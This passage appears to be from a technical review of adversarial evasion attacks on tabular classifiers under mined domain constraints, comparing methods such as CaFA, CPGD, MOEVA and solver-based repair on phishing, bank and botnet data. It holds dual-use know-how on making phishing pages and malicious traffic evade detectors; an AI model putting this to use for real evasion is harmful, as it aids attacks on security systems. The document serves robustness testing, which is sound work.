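If a tester picks the constraint set with the highest F1 score, the reference rules become part of the learning process. Deutch and Frost acknowledge that writing these rules takes some domain knowledge, which the tester was short of to begin with. A tester who has such rules can add them to T. This guarantees that T rejects every row that breaks them, but not that it rejects rows that break rules nobody thought of.

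The solution is to choose the constraint set with some reference rules and test it with others, keeping overlapping rules in the same group. The four bank rules form three groups, so the tester could choose with two and test with the third, repeating this until each group has been used for testing. Ben-Tov and colleagues' phishing experiment offers some evidence of this kind, because the size they had chosen on the bank data, 5,000 constraints with one partner each, was also roughly the best for phishing, where the reference rules were different. They used the same size for Adult but reported no reference rules, so the soundness of that set is unknown.

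### Checks without reference rules

Several checks of completeness need only more real rows. A random split puts rows from the same weeks, customers and machines on both sides, which makes the held-out rows easier to accept. If the table has dates, the tester can learn T from the earlier rows and apply it to the later ones. If T rejects 12% of held-out rows in a random split but 30% of rows from a later period, it has probably learned patterns specific to the earlier period, unless the domain has changed. If the table has no dates, the tester can check for the same weakness by keeping all rows from each customer or machine on the same side of the split.

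As with density thresholds, the tester should compute the rejection rate for each group, including each label. About 11.6% of the bank's clients bought the service, so a constraint set that rejects 11.7% of clients could in the worst case reject nearly every buyer. An attack that starts from buyers would then have almost no valid rows. Small groups need more held-out rows than Ben-Tov and colleagues used. A group that makes up 2% of the table has about 30 members in a sample of 1,500, and even if T accepts all of them, the group's true rejection rate could be as high as 9.5%.

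The held-out rows that the classifier gets wrong are also useful. The neural network for the bank data has an accuracy of 89.0%, so a sample of 1,500 contains about 165 such rows. They are real data, and they lie in regions where the classifier makes mistakes, which are the regions an attack searches for. If T rejects a much larger share of them than of other rows, it will probably also reject valid adversarial rows at a high rate.

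Soundness is harder to check without known rules, but the tester can plant some. For example, the tester could add a made-up column whose value depends on the client's job, then mine the extended table and see whether T rejects rows where the column doesn't match the job. The tester can find out how much evidence the miner needs by planting rules that 30, 300 and 3,000 rows support. Adding a column that equals the sum of two others shows whether T detects small errors in an equation. Clauses and denial constraints will probably miss such errors. Planted rules reveal only the kinds of failure the tester thought of, and the extra columns make mining slower.

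A tester can estimate how many mined rules are accidental by shuffling a column and mining again. Shuffling keeps the column's values but moves them to random rows, so any relation the miner then finds between that column and the others is a coincidence. If 1,000 of the selected rules involve the client's job, and mining after shuffling the job column yields 300 such rules, then perhaps 30% of the original 1,000 are coincidences.

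An expert who can't list the rules of a domain may still recognise an impossible row. The tester can show the expert 100 adversarial rows that T accepts, mixed with real rows and unlabelled. If none of the 100 is impossible, then by the bound in the previous table, at most about 3% of the accepted adversarial rows are likely to be impossible. Unlike the other estimates, this one concerns the rows that the attack produced.

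### How strictness changes the measured success

The choice of constraint set can greatly change how robust a model appears. Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked the same bank classifier under sets of different sizes and measured the feasible success rate, the share of attacked rows that are both misclassified and accepted. As the F1 score of the set rose from 13% to about 80%, the feasible success rate fell from about 78% to about 30%. In their main experiments, two versions of the attack reached 27% and 28% under the 5,000 constraints, while both reached about 88% under the clauses with k = 1.

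Taken alone, the first result suggests that an attacker fails on nearly three rows in four, and the second that the attacker nearly always succeeds. The clauses make the model look weaker than it is if they let through impossible rows, as their soundness of 7.9% suggests. The 5,000 constraints may make it look stronger than it is, because they reject 11.7% of ordinary clients and probably a larger share of valid rows in sparse parts of the table. Soundness rose much more than completeness fell between the smallest and the best set, so much of the drop from 78% to 30% may come from correctly rejecting impossible rows. But the experiment can't distinguish the impossible rows that the stricter set removed from the valid ones it removed.

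The estimates of C and S cannot be used to correct the success rate, as the attack's results before projection show. One version fooled the bank classifier on 77.1% of rows, but only 9.9% both fooled it and satisfied the 5,000 constraints, so T accepted about 13% of the misclassified rows. Even if all the misclassified rows were impossible, the soundness estimate implies that T should have accepted about 22% of them (24.9% of the 88.3% that it accepted beforehand), so no share of valid rows fits these numbers. This version of the attack changed about six of the 11 columns in its successful rows, while the soundness test may change only one. A row with more changes has more chances to break a rule, whether the rule is true or false.

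It is better to report attack results under two constraint sets, one sound and one complete. Every success under a sound set is a real weakness, but the set may reject many other attacks that would have worked, so it gives a low estimate of the success rate. A complete set gives a high estimate because it rejects no attack that could work. If the success rate under it is still low, that is evidence of robustness, provided the attack searches well. The bank clauses are nearly complete on ordinary rows, so they are a reasonable choice for the high estimate. The 5,000 constraints are a weaker choice for the low estimate because they accept a quarter of the planted violations. The set of 3.5 million constraints rejects all of those violations, but it would leave only 216 of the 1,500 held-out clients as acceptable starting rows, and Ben-Tov and colleagues report no attack results for it.

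## Attacking a model within mined rules and reading the result

The simplest way to use a learned constraint set T in an attack is to run the attack without T and then discard every row that violates T. A tester can also penalise violations during the search, or repair the violating rows with a solver afterwards.

Discarding rows that break the mined rules removes most of what an ordinary attack produces. When Ben-Tov and colleagues ran PGD against their phishing classifier, it fooled the model on every page, but only 0.3% of the changed rows satisfied their 5,000 denial constraints. That figure is weak evidence of robustness, because PGD did not search for rows that satisfy the constraints.

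CPGD, a version of PGD with penalties, turns each rule into a function that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. Simonetto and colleagues give these translations:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| R and Q | the penalty for R plus the penalty for Q |
| R or Q | the smaller of the two penalties |

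A row satisfies a denial constraint if at least one of the constraint's comparisons is false, so the penalty is the size of the smallest change that would make one false. Suppose a rule forbids pages that have both more than 60% empty links and more than 40% external links. A page with 70% empty links and 45% external links gets a penalty of 0.05, because lowering the external share from 45% to 40% would satisfy the rule.

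CPGD maximises the classifier's error minus the sum of the penalties, so it will break a rule if the gain in error is larger than the penalty. It also rarely satisfies an equation exactly. Some rules have no useful gradient, and TechTalks describes the genetic algorithm in MOEVA as convenient for these. MOEVA searches for rows that are misclassified, stay close to the original row and violate the rules as little as possible.

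Ben-Tov and colleagues prefer to repair rows after perturbing them. Their system, CaFA, first runs TabPGD, which scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers and switches categorical features from one whole category to another. A second stage, CWL0, reruns TabPGD repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that contributes least. A solver then repairs the rows that T rejects. The table gives the feasible success rate under the 5,000 denial constraints.

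| Use of the rules | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard (TabPGD with CWL0) | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
| Penalise (CPGD) | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| Penalise (MOEVA) | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| Repair (TabPGD with CWL0, then solver) | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

Only a comparison of the first and last lines isolates the effect of the rules, because both use the same attack, TabPGD. CPGD differs from TabPGD in many other ways, including how much it can change each feature. Its limit is nominally 100, while TabPGD's is one thirtieth of the feature's range. So CPGD's poor results on phishing don't show that penalties are a bad idea.

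### Projection with a solver

Projection means changing a rejected row until T accepts it. Sheatsley and colleagues introduced the procedure for mined clauses in their 2021 paper, and Ben-Tov and colleagues use it with small changes:

1. If T already accepts the row, leave it alone.
2. For each feature, count the clauses that its current value satisfies by itself.
3. Free the features with the lowest counts, up to a set budget, and hold all the others at their current values.
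4. Ask a solver for values of the free features that make T accept the row.
5. Give the repaired row to the classifier and check that the label is still wrong.

Sheatsley and colleagues call the features freed in the third step the most constrained, while Ben-Tov and colleagues call them the least constrained. Freeing these features makes sense under either name, because changing a value that satisfies few clauses can break only those few.

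The last step is necessary because the solver doesn't take the classifier into account. In the protocol example, T requires TCP for SSH and UDP for NTP. Suppose the classifier correctly flags a TCP-SSH connection, and the attack evades it by changing the protocol, which gives the impossible row UDP-SSH. The protocol and the service each satisfy one clause, so the counts are tied. If the tester frees the protocol, the only solution is TCP, which restores the original row. If the tester frees the service, the solver can return UDP-DNS or UDP-NTP, and the classifier may mislabel one, both or neither. Asking the solver for several solutions and trying each on the classifier would take little effort here.

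Sheatsley and colleagues use DPLL, a classic algorithm for logical formulas. It tries a value for one free feature, works out what that forces for the others, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Because their clauses apply to bins, a repaired number moves to the nearest edge of its new bin. They free at most 20% of the features, which is two of the ten phishing columns. A typical column has two or three bins, so there are about six possible combinations.

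Ben-Tov and colleagues use Z3, a solver that also handles arithmetic, so it can work with the exact numbers in denial constraints and limit how much each value changes. They free at most 50% of the features, or five of the phishing columns, and use binary search to find the fewest free features that allow a solution. Binary search works because the solver can leave an extra free feature unchanged, so freeing one more never removes a solution. With at most five columns, three calls to the solver are enough.

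The constraint layer that Dyrmishi and colleagues attach to generators also does repair, but it changes columns in a fixed order and needs rules in a restricted form. A solver can go back and try another combination, which matters when T contains thousands of overlapping rules.

### Why changing few features helps

If a row obeyed every rule before the attack, the attack can break only rules that involve a column it changed. Of the 45 pairs that ten columns form, changing two columns leaves 28 untouched, while changing six leaves only six. On the phishing data, TabPGD changed an average of 5.5 columns in its successful rows, and CWL0 changed 2.1. The share of rows that T accepted before any repair rose from 19.4% with TabPGD to 49.6% with CWL0.

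Sheatsley and colleagues had seen the same effect. Their attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), changes the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its rows broke the learned clauses, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. DPLL could repair almost all of CSP's rejected rows, but it failed on about 40% of PGD's rows in the phishing data.

After repair, however, CWL0's advantage can disappear. On the phishing data, TabPGD had a feasible success rate of 67.0% alone and 58.5% with CWL0. Of the rows that became acceptable through repair, about 69% were still misclassified without CWL0, compared with about 25% with it. This is probably because CWL0 removes every change the attack doesn't need, which leaves rows just across the classifier's boundary, where any further change can push them back. On the bank and Adult data, the two versions finished within about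 a percentage point of each other. A tester who plans to repair rows should therefore try both.

### Obeying the rules at every step

In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues kept the row acceptable throughout the search, so that it never needed repair. They found that the rules sometimes confined the search to small regions around the original row, which they call "archipelagos".

In the bank data, for example, a client with no earlier contact must have the outcome "unknown", and a client with one contact must have a known outcome. Switching a client from one kind to the other requires changing both the number of contacts and the outcome, since changing only one breaks the rule. An attack that changes one column at a time and must obey the rule after each change can never make this switch. An attack that repairs its rows at the end can, because it is allowed to break the rule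 temporarily.

CAPGD, the successor to CPGD, repairs rows at every step, which improved its success rate. The repair applies only to equations in which one feature equals an expression in the others. For example, if a step raises the loan debt, CAPGD recomputes the total debt. It lets the row break other relations temporarily. It also starts a second search from a random nearby row in case the first gets stuck.

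In *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) propose TCGE, an algorithm that can be added to existing attacks and applies the largest change that breaks no constraint. They tested it in four domains, with attackers who know the model's internals and attackers who do not, and report that it adds little running time and outperforms an attack designed for constrained tables.

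They also describe its rows as guaranteed to be valid and evasive. Validity depends on the constraints the tester supplies, so with mined rules the guarantee is only that T accepts the row. Evasion can't be guaranteed for every row, since a classifier may correctly label every valid row within reach. Looking for the largest permitted change could also be risky with a loose T, because the attack will tend to end on invalid rows that T accepts, such as rows inside a box but just past a limit on a sum.

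### Keeping the row's purpose

A changed row can be possible and still be useless to the attacker. If someone slows a denial-of-service flow to the rate of ordinary browsing, the classifier may label it normal, but that label is correct because the flow no longer disrupts the service. When the original traffic or program is available, the tester can replay the changed version and check whether the attack still works. A tester who has only a table of features often can't do this.

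Sheatsley and colleagues use class-specific feature ranges as a substitute. Each numeric feature must stay between the smallest and largest values observed for the row's original class, and each categorical feature must take a value observed in that class. In their network data, denial-of-service flows have packet rates between about 0.75 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attack that starts from such a flow must keep the packet rate in that range. They apply the ranges during both the attack and repair.

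The ranges can be too strict for rare classes. If a class has 99 training rows, a new row of that class has a 2% chance of falling outside the observed range in any one numerical column. With ten independent columns, the chance of falling outside at least one range is 18%. For a class with 5,000 rows, such as the phishing pages, the same ten-column chance is about 0.4%.

The ranges can also be too loose, because they treat each feature separately. A flow with the lowest observed packet rate, the shortest duration and the fewest bytes would pass, even though there may never have been a harmful flow with all three. A single mislabelled row can also widen a range. For some attacks, the features contain little information about whether the attack would still achieve its purpose. For example, the proportions of different links on a phishing page are poor evidence of whether the page would still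 deceive anyone.

A class range is therefore a guess about what the attacker needs, whereas T is a guess about what can exist. It is better to count rejections from each separately, because merging them into one filter hides which of them rejected a row.

### Do the rules make models robust?

The 2021 paper concludes that constrained domains are inherently more robust than images. Its evidence is that up to 82% of the rows PGD generated violated the learned clauses, and that projecting the phishing rows restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

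However, the paper counts a row as correctly classified if the solver fails to repair it. DPLL failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing rows, enough to account for all of the restored accuracy. Ben-Tov and colleagues later compiled a comparison that supports this reading. It lists 60% of the 2021 attack's rows as accepted after projection and 60% as both accepted and misclassified. If those figures are right, the model misclassified every accepted row, and it appeared robust because the solver, which could change only two features, failed to repair the rest.

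Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked a phishing classifier under the same kind of clauses, with k = 1:

| Attack | Accepted before projection | Feasible success after projection |
|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |
| PGD, tuned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| 2021 PGD, rerun by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 2.8% | 32.4% |
| 2021 PGD, as reported earlier | 25.0% | 60.0% |
| CSP, as reported earlier | 80.0% | 60.0% |

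The gap between 87.6% and 32.4% exaggerates the improvement. Sheatsley and colleagues had not released their code, so the rerun used a new implementation, which scored much lower than the original 60%. Even the gap between 87.6% and 60% has several possible causes. The later experiment used a larger network, formed its bins differently and let the solver free more features. The 2021 attacks were also restricted to class-specific ranges, a restriction that Ben-Tov and colleagues don't mention for their own. The tuned PGD is the fairest comparison, and it still scores about 20 points lower than CaFA.

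These results support a narrower conclusion than either paper draws. Rules only remove rows an attacker could otherwise use, so they can lower the attack's success rate but can't raise it. But every success CaFA found is a row that fools the model and satisfies the clauses, so the clauses can protect at most 12.4% of the phishing rows. The larger protection reported in 2021 came from a weak attack.

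We do not yet know whether a domain's real rules protect a model, because clauses with k = 1 are loose. Under the stricter denial constraints, the highest feasible success rate against any network that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested was 67.0% on phishing, 43.7% on Adult and 28.4% on the bank data, so the real rules could offer substantial protection. However, some attacks counted as failures may have produced valid rows that T wrongly rejected, and a better attack might succeed in other cases.

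Simonetto and colleagues provide independent evidence that a weak attack can easily make a model look robust. They tested five neural networks that detect botnet traffic, using 360 linear rules known in advance. They attacked only rows that the model labelled correctly, and counted rule-breaking results as failed attacks. The table gives each model's accuracy on botnet rows.

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA |
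|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

A tester who ran only the gradient attack would have called all five models robust. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy under attack to zero, and the combined attack did the same to RLN and VIME when given ten times as many search rounds. TabTransformer and STG withstood these attacks. They may be robust under these rules, or an attack that nobody has tried may defeat them.

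Attacks with the same name can give very different results. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this work, reports that CPGD cut the accuracy of a TabTransformer phishing model from 93.6% to 21.8%. In the 2024 paper, CPGD only cut it to 91.9%, apparently for the same model and distance limit. The two papers describe different ways of scaling the gradient in CPGD, which could explain the gap.

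### Eleven real phishing pages

The feasible success rate is circular because CaFA uses T both to repair rows and to judge them, so a repair can raise the score even if T is wrong about the domain. To check this, Ben-Tov and colleagues went back to the problem space with 11 recent phishing pages that their classifier had detected. They computed each page's features, ran several attacks on the resulting rows, and tried to build a page that matched each changed row. They recorded whether the page could be built and whether it evaded the classifier.

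With the best versions of the attack, up to about 55% of the pages evaded detection and looked the same as before. Obeying structure constraints meant that some of the changed rows could be built into pages, and changing fewer features helped further. Adding the mined denial constraints brought no improvement over changing few features, although they had raised the success rate from 47.4% to 58.5% in the table-based test on the same kind of data.

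The constraints mined from the phishing data cover only coarse dependencies. An attack that changes about two features will seldom break a coarse rule, so there were few real mistakes to correct with T. Repair also raised the average number of changed features in successful rows from 2.1 to 3.1 in the table-based test, and each extra change could break a dependency that T doesn't contain.

Six of 11 pages would be 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from the mined rules, and it covers only one domain. The published dataset also didn't include the code that computed its features, so the researchers had to write their own, and small differences could affect which pages evade the model. Even so, this is the best available check on whether satisfying a mined set makes a row realistic, because the test doesn't depend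 on T.

### Attackers who do not know the rules

An attacker outside the organisation may not know how the features relate to one another. The 2023 benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues defines five levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to a separate dataset from the same source, and pairs each with an attacker who knows these relations and one who does not. In the deployment they describe, a monitoring system quarantines any row that breaks a constraint, so an uninformed attacker's row can be caught before its misclassification has any effect.

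The effect of not knowing the constraints varies by attack. The research behind CPGD and MOEVA, as quoted by TechTalks, concluded that "adversarial attacks unaware of domain constraints fail". That holds for ordinary PGD, which had feasible success rates between 0.3% and 4.9% under the denial constraints. But TabPGD with CWL0 did much better without access to the rules, keeping 81% of its full success rate on phishing, 59% on the bank data and 63% on Adult.

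Against TabNet, a different type of network, the attack lost more:

| Dataset | CaFA without rules | CaFA with rules | MOEVA without rules | MOEVA with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 30.0% | 44.1% | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| Bank | 9.2% | 17.6% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Adult | 22.0% | 43.7% | 27.2% | 30.7% |

Without the mined rules, MOEVA was the stronger attack on two of the three datasets. A tester modeling an uninformed attacker therefore can't just take the attack that works best with the rules and remove its access to them.

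Keeping the rules secret is a fragile defence, since an attacker with a similar dataset can mine rules too. Defenders may not need the rules for training. In the 2023 benchmark, adversarial training on rows that ignored the constraints raised a TabTransformer loan model's accuracy under attack from 13.5% to 70.8%. But in the 2024 paper, the same kind of training cut a TabNet loan model's accuracy to zero on unattacked test rows, all of which were rejected loans.

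### What a test report should state

A report should state who wrote the rules, or which data, miner and tolerance produced them, and how the tester chose the final set. It should also give estimates of the share of valid rows that T rejects and the share of planted violations that it accepts, along with the reference rules used for the second estimate.

The description of the attack should include the attacker's knowledge, the limit on changes, the number of steps and the budget for repair. One attack is rarely enough. In the 2024 experiments, CAPGD and MOEVA each succeeded on hundreds of rows where the other failed. Running the faster CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the remaining rows was up to five times as fast as running MOEVA on everything. The tester should also increase the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and report that number.

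Results belong in the report both with and without T, and failures need to be split into two groups. A row that T accepts and the model labels correctly is some evidence of robustness. A row for which the attack never found an acceptable version may only be evidence of a weak solver or an overly strict T. The bank experiment, with CWL0 and the 5,000 denial constraints, would give these entries:

| Entry | Bank classifier |
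|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Denial constraints mined from about 39,000 rows, 1% tolerance |
| Valid rows that T rejects | 11.7% of 1,500 held-out clients |
| Planted violations that T accepts | 24.9%, based on four reference rules |
| Attack | Full knowledge of the model; numbers move by up to 1/30 of their range; repair may free half the columns |
| Misclassified, ignoring T | 78.1% |
| Misclassified and accepted, without repair | 16.0% |
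| Misclassified and accepted, after repair | 27.3% |
| Accepted but correctly classified, after repair | 39.1% |
| Still rejected after repair | 33.6% |
| Misclassified and accepted under the looser k = 1 clauses | 87.8% |

The table still doesn't show how many rows the model mislabelled before the attack. The published success formula doesn't exclude them, so with an accuracy of 89.0%, up to 11 of the 27.3 percentage points could come from clients the model had already mislabelled.
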